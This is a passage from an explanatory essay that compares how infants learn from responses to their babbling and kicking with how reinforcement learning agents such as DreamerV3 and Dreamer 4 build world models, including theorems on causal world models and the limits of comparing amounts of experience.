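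Observations of ordinary interaction also fit poorly with the idea that an adult's response simply rewards the sound before it. Warlaumont describes a study in which ten-month-olds who had just made a vowel-like sound were more likely to make another if an adult responded. Twelve-month-olds were more likely to make another consonant–vowel syllable after a response, but less likely to make another vowel-like sound. By that age, a reply to a vowel may prompt the infant to try something else.

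### Moving shapes with the voice

A mother's response is familiar and affectionate as well as timely. *Did I just do that?* (Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues, 2021) replaced her with a tablet to test whether infants would learn from the contingency alone. The tablet displayed a colourful shape within 160 milliseconds of the start of an infant's sound. The shape moved while the sound lasted and grew as the sound got louder.

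Thirty infants aged about 6.5 months controlled the shapes with their voices for five minutes. Another 30 watched videos of shapes that the first group had produced. Before this, all the infants had played with toys for five minutes while the tablet recorded how much they usually vocalised.

The researchers' planned comparison found no effect of control. On average, the infants with control went from 22.4 sounds during toy play to 29.2 with the shapes, and the others went from 20.3 to 24.3. The first group's rise was larger by 2.8 sounds, but a difference in recording could account for this. The tablet recording the infants with control moved from the floor to in front of them, while the others' tablet stayed on the floor. When the researchers played recordings of ten infants to the tablet from both distances, it detected 3.3 more sounds from close up.

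A different comparison suggested that infants had learned. Of the 30 infants who had control, 25 vocalised more in the second half of the session than in the first, compared with 14 of the 29 infants in the comparison group who vocalised at all. But the researchers chose this comparison after looking at the counts for the last ten infants with control. When they left those ten out, the figures were 16 of 20 and 9 of 19. These similar results make a chance finding less likely, though a new experiment should still test it.

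The difference over time also suggests that infants with control were quieter at first. They may have paused to watch the shapes, as infants in mobile experiments sometimes freeze when the mobile moves.

An experimenter still held the tablet and knew which group each infant was in. Among the last ten infants in each group, those with control looked at the experimenter or the person filming for an average of 39 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the others. Smiles could have encouraged them to vocalise. However, two coders who saw only the experimenter's face could not tell which group an infant was in, and infants with control looked at the experimenter less in the second half, when most of them vocalised more.

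### When an adult stops responding

By five months, babies have had a lot of experience with people who respond to them. In 1978, Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face paradigm to test what babies expect of these people. An adult first plays normally with a baby, then becomes unresponsive with a neutral expression, and finally resumes playing.

Diprossimo and colleagues cite four studies in which infants aged five to six months made more non-crying sounds during the still-face phase than before it. Their rate of vocalising rose and then fell, like an extinction burst. In another study, babies smiled and made calm sounds at the unresponsive adult more often at two months than at one month. Babies did this more if their mothers usually responded promptly to their sounds.

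Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* reports a similar link in research from Goldstein's laboratory. The more responsive a caregiver was, the more the infant seemed to expect its sounds to affect strangers too. The infants may have learned this from experience, but the link is a correlation. Sociable babies may both attract more responses and try harder to regain a stranger's attention.

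During the still face, the adult stops smiling, talking and moving at the same time, so the baby may vocalise because it is upset or because the adult has left a silence to fill. Babies' responses also vary. In *Before the First Word*, Sivaraman describes some infants who looked away and vocalised less when caregivers stopped responding appropriately, and others who repeatedly tried to re-engage them.

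Above all, the method depends on expectations babies already have, so it can't show how babies acquired them. To study that, researchers have to give babies something new that responds to their voices.

### A car and a toy monkey

The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment in which Venditti and colleagues gave some seven-month-olds a small car that rolled forward and played a recorded vowel. Other infants met an unfamiliar person who made a similar sound, smiled and touched the infant's shoulder. The car or person responded to some infants' babbling about as often as their own caregiver did, and with others acted on a schedule that did not depend on their sounds.

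After ten minutes, or 20 by Diprossimo and colleagues' account, the car or person stopped responding. Every group then became more vocal, including those whose sounds had never had any effect, so the increase alone doesn't show that infants had detected a contingency. Seeing an interesting thing stop moving may be enough to make a baby vocalise. But infants who had played with the responsive car vocalised most, and they also grabbed and moved it. The car's earlier responses had affected what they did, even though it was not a person and did not imitate them.

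Diprossimo and colleagues tested infants aged five to six months with a plush monkey that repeated the infants' sounds and moved its head. An experimenter demonstrated the monkey until the infant made a sound, or for two minutes at most, and then hid behind a curtain. The mother was also out of sight. The monkey repeated the infant's sounds for three minutes, and then the experimenter switched it off for up to two and a half minutes.

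The researchers kept 30 infants and excluded 25, one for making no sounds while the monkey was responding and the other 24 for becoming too unhappy to continue. Among the 30, vocalising increased by about 5 per cent with each 15-second interval while the monkey was on, or roughly 60 per cent over the 11 intervals in the analysis. But the infants were especially quiet in the first interval, and when the researchers left it out, the rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

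As Diprossimo and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment had no control condition in which the monkey made sounds regardless of what the infants did. The infants may have vocalised more because they detected that the monkey was answering them, because they had needed a few seconds to get used to being alone with it, or because they kept hearing its voice. In the tablet experiment, infants without control did not generally vocalise more as time went on, which makes it less likely that time alone caused the rise, although watching silent shapes is very different from listening to a monkey.

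After the experimenter switched the monkey off, average vocalising rose and then fell, but the pattern was not a significant extinction burst. As in the mobile experiments, a burst could have been hidden by averaging across infants or by the most upset infants dropping out. Diprossimo and colleagues note that animals also sometimes show bursts when experimenters stop rewarding them, so even a clear burst would not have settled what the infants understood.

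They also suggest that imitation helps infants learn quickly, because their infants took only three minutes, whereas Venditti's older infants had 20. That comparison is weak because Venditti and colleagues did not test whether less time would have been enough. The infants with the tablet seemed to learn within five minutes from shapes that followed the length and loudness of their voices but imitated no speech sounds. A better test would compare the monkey with one that answered just as promptly but always made the same noise.

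### How much reinforcement explains

*Contingency drives children's vocal behavior* (Sivaraman and Pelaez, 2026) reviews research on two kinds of response: imitation and "parentese", which is the high, slow, exaggerated speech that many adults use with babies. Sivaraman and Pelaez are behaviour analysts, who explain behaviour mainly by its consequences. FIU News summarises their conclusions in *Goo goo ga ga is more than just baby talk* (2026). Both kinds of response increase children's vocalising, but imitation has the stronger effect, including in children with autism, Down syndrome and developmental delays. An immediate response is often far more effective than one that comes seconds later.

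Timing also affects how infants learn from moving their limbs. Keren-Portnoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants aged six to eight months moved an arm to turn on lights and sounds. A delay of one or two seconds weakened their learning, and a three-second delay prevented it.

*Contingency drives children's vocal behavior* discusses automatic reinforcement, a mechanism in which an action produces its own reward. A baby that often hears "mama" while someone comforts it might come to enjoy similar sounds, including its own. It could then practise them with nobody there to respond. This would connect the two kinds of feedback, because other people's voices would help determine which of its own sounds a baby likes. Automatic reinforcement might also help explain why babies vocalise so much when nobody is talking to them.

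The review makes a good case that prompt responses increase babbling. As with kicking, though, the increase doesn't show whether babies expect the response or repeat what brought a reward. In their introduction to a 2026 collection of papers on learning from social interaction, Luchkina, Elmlinger and Goldstein write that it is still unclear how such interaction produces its benefits.

### Programs that learn to babble

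Computer models make the possible mechanisms explicit. The earliest ones that Warlaumont reviews used motor babbling, sending random muscle commands to a simulated vocal tract. They strengthened the connections between those commands and the sounds they produced. After enough practice, such a model could produce a target sound within its range.

An infant can't exactly reproduce an adult's speech sounds because its vocal tract is smaller and shaped differently. Even a good infant "ah" differs acoustically from an adult's, so a program that simulates an infant can't find the right movement just by searching for an identical sound. Some models solve this with a simulated caregiver that imitates the infant. When the infant makes its version of "ah" and the caregiver answers with an adult version, the infant can pair the two. The response gives the infant information, whether or not it is also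 rewarding, but it must clearly relate to the sound the infant has just made. If real infants also learn this way, caregivers' imitation and the timing of their responses would have another role in vocal learning.

Random commands are also inefficient, since many combinations of muscle movements don't produce anything like speech. Warlaumont and Finnegan's 2016 model narrows the search with reward:

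1. A small simulated network of brain cells fires spontaneously and drives the muscles that open and close the mouth.
2. Most of the resulting sounds are simple vowels, but occasionally one contains something like a consonant.
3. Those sounds trigger a surge of simulated dopamine, a chemical that brains use in learning from reward.
4. The dopamine speeds up learning in the network, so the activity that produced the sound becomes more likely to recur.

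The model gradually produces more syllables. The reward could stand for a caregiver's response or for the infant's own excitement at the sound, so the result does not show which one matters in real infants.

In a 2014 model by Moulin-Frier and colleagues, the agent moves randomly for a short period, then switches to goal babbling, with sounds as its goals. It favours goals on which it is improving quickly and avoids those that are too easy or still too difficult. It masters silence first, then single vowel-like sounds, then sequences of two. As its skills improve, it chooses more often to imitate sounds it hears from others.

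These two models suggest different explanations for why deaf infants start producing syllables late. An agent that learns by comparing its sounds with its goals can't learn without hearing itself. In Warlaumont and Finnegan's model, caregivers could still reward syllables that the infant couldn't hear. The delay fits the goal-based model better, but it doesn't rule out Warlaumont and Finnegan's, because deaf infants may get fewer replies.

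Neither model includes the effects that sounds can have on the world. Forestier and Oudeyer's 2017 agent has an arm, a voice and a caregiver who knows the names of three objects. When the agent says one of the names, the caregiver moves that object within reach. When the agent grasps an object, the caregiver says its name. After the same number of attempts at imitating names and meaningless sounds, the agent was better at imitating the names. It had more reason to master them because it could also use them to get objects.

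This is closer to knowing what babbling can cause. However, the caregiver always follows the same rules, so the agent doesn't face the uncertainty of a real infant, whose parent may be busy, tired or already on the way over.

### Songbirds practising alone

Young male zebra finches learn their songs largely without anyone rewarding each attempt. They memorise an adult's song and then practise until their own resembles it. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that learners like these must construct an internal reward function by comparing what they hear themselves sing with what they remember. In its simplest form, the calculation might be:

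reward = −(distance from the remembered song)

learning signal = reward − expected reward

A bird that usually sings a note 50 hertz too low expects a reward of −50. If it misses by only 20 hertz, its learning signal is −20 − (−50) = +30. The note is still wrong, but it is better than expected, so it is worth repeating.

Evidence from birds' brains fits this general idea. *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* describes a dopamine-producing region whose activity changes when finches perceive errors in their own singing. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copied an adult's song less well after researchers depleted dopamine in Area X, a brain region involved in song learning.

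Dopamine appears to do more than signal how well a finished attempt went. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found brief dopamine surges at the beginning of song sequences. The surges first came later in the sequence and moved to the beginning as the birds learned. When the researchers suppressed dopamine signalling at those moments in adult birds, their songs gradually but severely deteriorated. Finches may also do more than repeat what has gone well. Zai, Stepien and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird*, conclude that finches can plan vocal changes to reach a goal.

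A babbling baby could use similar signals when it listens to itself, but Warlaumont notes that researchers can't easily record infants' brain activity while they vocalise. The finch's task is also narrower, because it tries to match one remembered song, while a baby needs sounds it can combine into thousands of words.

Young male cowbirds refine their songs by watching for the small wing movements adult females make in response, and Goldstein and his colleagues see a parallel with how babies respond to smiles and touches. The psychologist Michael Owren told Science News that the two kinds of learning may not share a mechanism. Only male cowbirds learn songs this way, and only from females, so the process may be highly specialised.

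Social contingency does not always noticeably improve learning. In *Influence of behavioural contingency on developmental song learning in young zebra finches* (2026), researchers built a robot bird that answered young finches' calls, and turned and sang when they perched nearby. The finches spent more time near it than other finches spent near an unresponsive robot. They also copied its song slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

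Babbling may also prepare birds to learn. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, found that young songbirds began to memorise the adult's song only after they had started babbling. If babbling also prepares human infants to listen, even briefly, that could help explain why speech influenced them when it came right after they made a sound but not at other times.

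### A reward that changes with the child

*Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes a feedback loop in which adults respond more often to speech-like sounds, and infants then make more of them. Caregivers also change how they respond as the child develops, whereas engineers usually give a reinforcement learning agent a fixed rule for scoring its actions.

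Suppose a caregiver answers 30 per cent of vowel-like sounds and 60 per cent of syllables. A baby who makes 90 vowel-like sounds and 10 syllables will get 27 replies to the vowels and 6 to the syllables. If the baby just counted replies, it would conclude that vowels work better. A reward learner that estimates the average number of replies per attempt would settle near 0.3 for vowels and 0.6 for syllables, and start to favour syllables.

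Now suppose the child can say syllables easily, and the caregiver answers only 20 per cent of them but 60 per cent of words. The same learner has a reason to try words. It would have no such reason under a fixed rule that kept giving a reward of 0.6 for syllables and no more for words. Caregivers can therefore keep raising the standard without planning to, because they find new sounds more interesting.

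Sivaraman's advice to caregivers and therapists relies on this kind of adjustment. She recommends imitating a child's sounds at first, then gradually introducing new ones and watching how the child responds. She warns that older children may dislike being imitated, though younger infants enjoy it.

Infants influence their caregivers in return. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* describes an experiment in which mothers watched their four-month-olds on a screen and tried to make them happy by talking to them. The babies could not hear them. An experimenter, out of the camera's view, entertained some babies when their mothers' pitch rose and others when it fell. The mothers whose babies appeared to enjoy higher speech raised their pitch more than the other mothers did. Like the babies in the other experiments, these mothers were learning from the responses they got.

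## How reinforcement learning agents build world models

The simulated infants and babbling programs described so far mostly learn about one limb, one mobile or one voice. Some reinforcement learning agents learn to predict much more, including how everything in their view changes when they act. They do this with a world model, a learned predictor of the results of their actions. Engineers also use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can refer to video generators, learned simulators and even policies that contain a model only implicitly.

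DreamerV3 is a widely used agent with an explicit world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from controlling simulated robots to playing video games. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) built on it to compare 24 intrinsic rewards.

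### Once around the loop

DreamerV3 repeats the following steps:

1. **Act.** A neural network called the actor picks an action based on the agent's internal state, with some randomness. It does not look ahead.
2. **Store.** The agent saves what it observed, what it did, the reward it received and whether the episode ended.
3. **Encode.** An encoder compresses each stored observation x, such as an image, into a compact code z. A running memory, h, carries information forward from earlier steps.
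4. **Predict.** The world model combines the previous memory, code and action into a new h. From h alone, it predicts the next z before the encoder processes the next observation.
5. **Practise.** Starting from a stored moment, the actor and the world model generate an imagined sequence of 16 steps. The actor then becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to better results than expected.
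6. **Act again.** The improved actor returns to the real environment and collects new experience.

An imagined sequence of sixteen steps often ends before reaching a reward, so a third network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

DreamerV3 trains its actor, the network that chooses actions, on sequences generated by its world model. It does not use the model to plan ahead when it acts. This makes it harder to interpret a test like the one in which someone cuts the ribbon between a baby's leg and a toy. Even if DreamerV3's world model correctly predicted that kicking would no longer move the toy, the actor might keep kicking until it had trained on that prediction.

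### What the model learns to predict

The memory at time t depends on the previous memory, code and action:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

Training then adjusts the networks to make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The *prediction loss* measures how well the model can reconstruct what happened from h and z:

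prediction loss = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

Here x is the observation, r is the reward and c records whether the episode continued. Each term is small if the model gave a high probability to what happened. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Minimizing this part of the loss forces the code to keep information about the scene.

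The *dynamics loss* compares two probability distributions over the code. The first, p, is the prediction the model made from its memory. The second, q, is what the encoder produced once it had the observation:

dynamics loss = max(1, KL(q, p))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p predicts outcomes that follow q. Suppose the code's single part records whether a toy is swinging, and the encoder gives a 90 per cent probability that it is. If the model predicted 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If it predicted 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. Any divergence below 1 counts as 1, so training stops refining predictions that are already close and concentrates on the prediction loss.

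The *representation loss* uses the same formula, but it updates the encoder instead of the predictor, so that the codes become easier to predict. Its weight is only 0.1 because the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code, which would hold no information about the image.

The loss trains this agent on the difference between what it predicted and what it then observed. No term in the loss distinguishes the cause of an event from a sign that reliably predicts it. A baby's brain may or may not do anything similar.

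### When the model is causal

The model learns P(next state | state, action). As with the influence score, this matches the result of an intervention if no confounder affects both the action and the next state. DreamerV3 nearly meets this condition when it learns from its own play, because its actions depend only on its internal state and chance.

The condition is harder to meet if an agent learns from recordings of people. Suppose players of a video game turn round whenever they hear a monster behind them, and the recordings have no sound. A model trained on these recordings could learn that turning round makes monsters appear.

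A model may correctly predict the effects of the agent's own actions but misrepresent how other things affect each other. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an agent that pulls a lever to operate a door. The door's position determines both whether a light is on and whether the agent gets a reward. Because the light and the reward go together, the agent may conclude that the light causes the reward. Its predictions will be right until somebody switches on the light by hand. The baby who had never seen anyone shake the crib's frame was in the same position.

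An agent can know the exact probability of every result of every action and still be unable to answer some causal questions. For example, a toy in each of two rooms might swing half the time, whether a baby kicks or rests. In the first room, kicking never makes a difference. In the second, two kinds of moment are equally common, one in which the toy swings only if the baby kicks and one in which it swings only if the baby rests. If the baby kicks and the toy swings, the toy would have swung without the kick in the first room but not in the second. Because the probabilities are the same in both rooms, the baby can't use them to work out which room it is in.

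Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that knowing the probable results of each intervention is not generally enough to determine what *would have* happened if the agent had acted differently. An exception is an environment in which every action has only one possible outcome.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent might not need a model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Many agents without explicit world models now perform a wide range of tasks. Two theorems address whether such agents must have learned a model anyway.

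Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof describes how to recover the model by questioning the agent:

1. Describe the environment as a network of variables connected by causes. The agent observes some of them, makes a decision and gets a score that depends on both the decision and the environment.
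2. Intervene on a variable, for example by fixing its value. Tell the agent about the change and record its decision, without letting it practise first.
3. Mix two interventions, so that the first happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise. Vary q until the agent's decision changes.
4. Use the value of q at which it changed to calculate a probability in the network.
5. Repeat this with other mixtures to work out the causes of everything that affects the score.

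For example, suppose a doctor scores a point for every patient she correctly labels as ill or healthy. All her patients undergo one of two interventions. With probability q they receive a certain drug, and otherwise they are cured. The chance that a patient is ill is then q × P(ill | do(drug)), and the doctor should answer "ill" when this exceeds 0.5. If she starts to do so at q = 0.625, her decisions show that she knows P(ill | do(drug)) is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

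If the agent's decisions are optimal, the procedure recovers the full causal network behind the score in almost all environments. If they are slightly worse than optimal, it recovers slightly wrong probabilities and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can use it to work out good decisions after a change.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with mixtures of those interventions. The original version also requires that the agent's decision not change anything in the environment that affects its score, which fits a doctor making a diagnosis but not a baby kicking a toy. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do change their environment.

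A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections. One is that the agent is told about each intervention, whereas a real agent has to notice changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt had argued that being told only makes the agent's task easier. An agent that copes without being told can ignore the extra information, so it must have the same knowledge. This seems logically right, but it doesn't show that any real agent can cope with so many changes.

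The post's other objection is that the theorem concerns the agent's behaviour, not how it works inside. Someone who knows the agent's decisions can reconstruct a causal model from them, but the agent may never use such a model. It could also pass the theorem's test with a huge table listing the right decision for every possible change. Infants have no such table, and when the number of possible changes is large, storing the causes takes much less memory than storing all the answers.

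### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an easier requirement, in which the agent stays in one unchanging environment but has to reach many different goals, some of which take many steps. The paper shows that the agent's choices must contain an accurate model of what its actions do.

To find out how often the agent believes a kick will swing a toy, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

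1. Give the agent a choice of two goals. It can press a left-hand button, then kick ten times and have the toy swing *at most* k times. Or it can press a right-hand button, then kick ten times and have the toy swing *more than* k times.
2. Note which button it presses first.
3. Repeat this with every value of k from 0 to 10.
4. Find the value of k at which the agent switches from right to left.

If a kick swings the toy 70 per cent of the time, there is a 65 per cent chance of more than six swings, but only a 38 per cent chance of more than seven. A perfect agent will therefore press the right-hand button when k is 6 and the left-hand one when k is 7. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is around 70 per cent, and can do the same for every action in every state.

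For a real probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for goals with ten steps and 0.02 for goals with 1,000. Rare events are harder to pin down. If P is only 0.01, the error for goals with 1,000 steps could still be 0.005, or nearly half of P. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing much about things that seldom happen.

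The theorem guarantees nothing about an agent whose goals can only be reached with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect, because the agent may only need to know which action is more likely to work. An infant who kicks to make a mobile move immediately is in much the same situation, so the theorem gives no reason to credit the infant with a world model. Evidence that the infant could combine kicking with other actions to reach a distant goal would be more relevant.

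The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, that the environment has a limited number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must choose its actions without randomness and meet the required success rate on every goal in the test. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average.

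Later work relaxed several of these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and observe only part of their environment. Nayebi proved a version that requires good performance only on average. He also showed that when agents can't observe everything, they need a memory that separates past experiences with different implications for the future. But they only need to remember the distinctions that their goals test.

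Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent *uses* its model to plan. They also point out that reaching new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. The agent with the lever could learn to open the door or turn on the light without knowing whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door. It would need to know which controls which if somebody rewired them.

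### Strong players with weak models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that agents that train with an explicit world model don't always have a good one. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the first to 21 points wins, so a player's score minus its opponent's can range from −21 to 21. The researchers trained DreamerV3 and four similar agents to play, then froze their world models and tested them separately.

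The games that an agent's model generated looked consistent when the agent's own policy chose the moves. But when the researchers let a different program, which had learned by playing real Pong, choose the moves, balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-air, and one model failed to respond properly to commands. The models had learned from the situations their own agents tended to get into, and the other program's moves led to different situations.

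In a second test, a new policy learned from scratch inside each frozen model and then played real Pong:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each Pong figure comes from a single training run per agent, but the problem also appeared in other games. When the test was repeated on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, the new policies did worse in at least 22 of them.

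A poor model can help to train a good player, perhaps because the agent keeps returning to the real game during normal training. If its policy moves into a situation that the model gets wrong, the agent soon collects real experience there and the model improves. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly supplies variations on recent experience and doesn't have to be reliable anywhere else. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue learning. Two agents got clearly worse and a third got slightly worse, but a fourth did not and the fifth showed no consistent pattern. The explanation therefore seems incomplete.

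These results show that success at a task is weak evidence that an agent has a good world model, even if it trains with a world model. They don't contradict the theorem about general agents, since winning at Pong is just one goal.

Lu and colleagues also tried penalising the models more heavily for errors in the part of the image that showed the ball. In a comparison that used one training method for all the policies, this raised the average scores of four of the five models by about 6 to 12 points. The best average was still only −1, and the researchers had to specify that the ball mattered.

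### Exploiting the model's mistakes

An agent that practises inside a model tends to favour actions whose worth the model overestimates. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, but the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so an agent that chooses the action with that estimate will usually choose one that is badly overrated.

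An agent may choose a plan that works only because its model of the world is wrong, a problem that *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls model exploitation. For example, an agent's model of a maze might wrongly allow it to pass through a wall, so that it expects to reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Such errors are most likely where the agent has little data. An agent that has never bumped into a particular wall may not have learned that it is solid.

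Engineers can reduce the problem by collecting more data where the model is wrong, or by penalising the agent for going where the model is uncertain. But more data may be expensive or dangerous to collect, and a cautious agent may miss good options. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people pairs of imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. Asking which is *better* could make things worse, because people might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

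Tests of the method used simple simulated environments. In mazes of ten squares by ten, the original models correctly predicted 87.6 per cent of moves. Accuracy rose to 97.2 per cent after 1,600 comparisons chosen mainly from places where the models were uncertain, and to 93.2 per cent with randomly chosen comparisons. However, the answers came from a program that knew the true rules, and real people would make mistakes.

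When babies overestimate what a kick can do, the result of each kick corrects them. They can't practise for long in an imagined world without returning to the real one, at least while awake. An agent that learns only from recordings never gets this kind of correction.

### Learning from video first

Learning from recordings still appeals to engineers because a half-trained robot can do damage while it experiments. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4 to learn the video game Minecraft without playing it. Players gather materials, make increasingly advanced tools and eventually dig for diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

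Dreamer 4 learns in three phases. It first learns to predict what comes next in videos, using the players' actions where they are available and a placeholder where they are not. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. A penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour keeps the policy near situations the videos cover, which should make it less likely to exploit the model's mistakes.

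The researchers also designed the network so that the policy could use information about the task but the world model's predictions could not depend on it. Otherwise, when a player's task was to chop wood, the model might learn to predict falling trees whatever the player did.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, with all the players' actions included. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 one-hour games and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the game. An agent that started from a general model of images and language and learned to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11 per cent of games.

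Dreamer 4's world model was more impressive than its rate of obtaining diamonds suggests. A person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the contents of the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how many recorded actions the model needed. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of those hours, then measured how closely its predictions matched real play. They scored accuracy on a scale from 0 per cent, for a model trained without actions, to 100 per cent, for a model trained with all of them.

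With ten hours of actions, the model scored 53 per cent on a measure of errors in individual pixels and 75 per cent on a measure of visual structure. With 100 hours, it scored 85 and 100 per cent, so actions for about 4 per cent of the video gave most of the benefit. In another test, the model received actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, but its training videos also showed two other regions that look very different. It still scored 76 and 80 per cent in those regions.

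These results suggest that an agent can learn what kinds of events happen from video, and then needs relatively little action data to learn which of them its own commands produce. The same could be true of infants, who watch other people long before they can do most of what they see. But there are several reasons not to conclude that acting is almost unnecessary:

- At 20 actions a second, ten hours of play contain 720,000 actions and 100 hours contain 7.2 million.
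- The videos recorded people who *were* acting. Leaving out the record of their key presses did not remove the effects of those presses from the screen.
- The game looked the same to the agent as it had to the players, whereas infants rarely see an action through the eyes of the person performing it.
- The researchers measured how accurate the pictures were, and did not test whether an agent with 100 hours of actions could find a diamond.

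### Comparing amounts of experience

In the standard mobile experiment, a three-month-old controls the mobile for nine minutes and kicks 10 to 30 times a minute, or 90 to 270 times in total. Keller and colleagues' agents explored for 1 million steps when they controlled simulated bodies and 5 million in a game of gathering and crafting. In the tests of adaptation, they then had another 200,000 to 500,000 steps to learn a particular task. Comparing kicks with steps is misleading in several ways, though it makes the infants seem to learn thousands of times faster.

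An agent's steps are hard to compare with an infant's kicks because the length of a step depends on the environment. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, nine minutes would contain 10,800 steps, and a million steps would last about 14 hours. In other environments, a single step can be a whole operation, such as gathering a piece of wood. Hours of experience are easier to compare, but the comparison means little unless simulated time runs at a realistic speed.

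The infants also had less to learn, since they only had to detect one connection, while the agents had to learn to control a body or navigate a game. The difference nearly disappears when simulated infants are given the mobile task. Spisak and colleagues' surprise-driven agent learned to favour the connected limb in minutes rather than hours, although its task was still simpler than a baby's.

A baby starts learning before the experimenter attaches the ribbon. If a three-month-old has spent five hours a day awake and moving, it has about 450 hours of experience, or 32 million steps at Minecraft's rate. Its nine minutes with the mobile are more like an agent's adaptation to a new task than the agent's entire training.

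Comparisons with adults have a similar problem. Scientific American (2025) reports that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond in Minecraft, while expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. The agent takes about 430 to 650 times as long, but its time includes learning the game from nothing, whereas the experts already knew the game and had spent years learning about objects, tools and digging.

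### Different conditions for learning

Unlike infants, agents usually learn in episodes, and the environment returns to a starting state after each one. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, let DreamerV3 agents explore a small grid of floor, ice and lava for a million steps. Falling into the lava ended the episode, and the agent could start again unharmed. In a simpler version of the experiment, an agent that sought only information explored most thoroughly but often slipped off the ice into the lava.

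A baby can't safely learn about danger this way. It does get something like a reset when an adult picks it up after a fall or lays it on its back under a mobile. Adults also remove many dangers before the baby can discover them. This makes the baby's mistakes less harmful, but it also means that other people select much of the data it learns from.

As a baby's legs get heavier and stronger, the same effort produces a different kick, so some of what the baby learned a month ago is out of date. DreamerV3 learns from stored experience as if old and new experience followed the same rules, and the theorem about general agents assumes that those rules never change. Most simulated bodies stay the same size throughout training. An agent whose limbs grew would be a better comparison with a baby, and it might need to discard some of its early experience.

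Infants get tired, hungry and bored, which limits a session to minutes. Agents don't need breaks and can reuse stored experience many times. DreamerV3 also trains on imagined steps, which don't count towards its real experience but require a lot of computation.

Infants and agents both start with advantages. Infants inherit a body, reflexes and a brain shaped by evolution, while agents get a network design, a list of possible actions and settings that engineers refined in earlier experiments. There is no common unit for measuring these advantages, so even an exact count of each learner's steps or hours of experience would leave out part of what it was given.

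Some comparisons of quantity are still fair. Researchers can compare two agents in the same environment by how many real steps each takes to reach the same level of skill. They can compare infants with agents by giving both the same new contingency and counting the attempts and minutes each needs before it favours the limb that produces the effect. To make this comparison useful, they would also have to report how long each had already been moving, what it could sense and how many infants dropped out. It is not fair to compare an infant's nine minutes under a mobile with an agent's million steps of training, because the infant is learning a single contingency in that time, while the million steps include nearly everything the agent has ever learned.

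## Choosing what to try next

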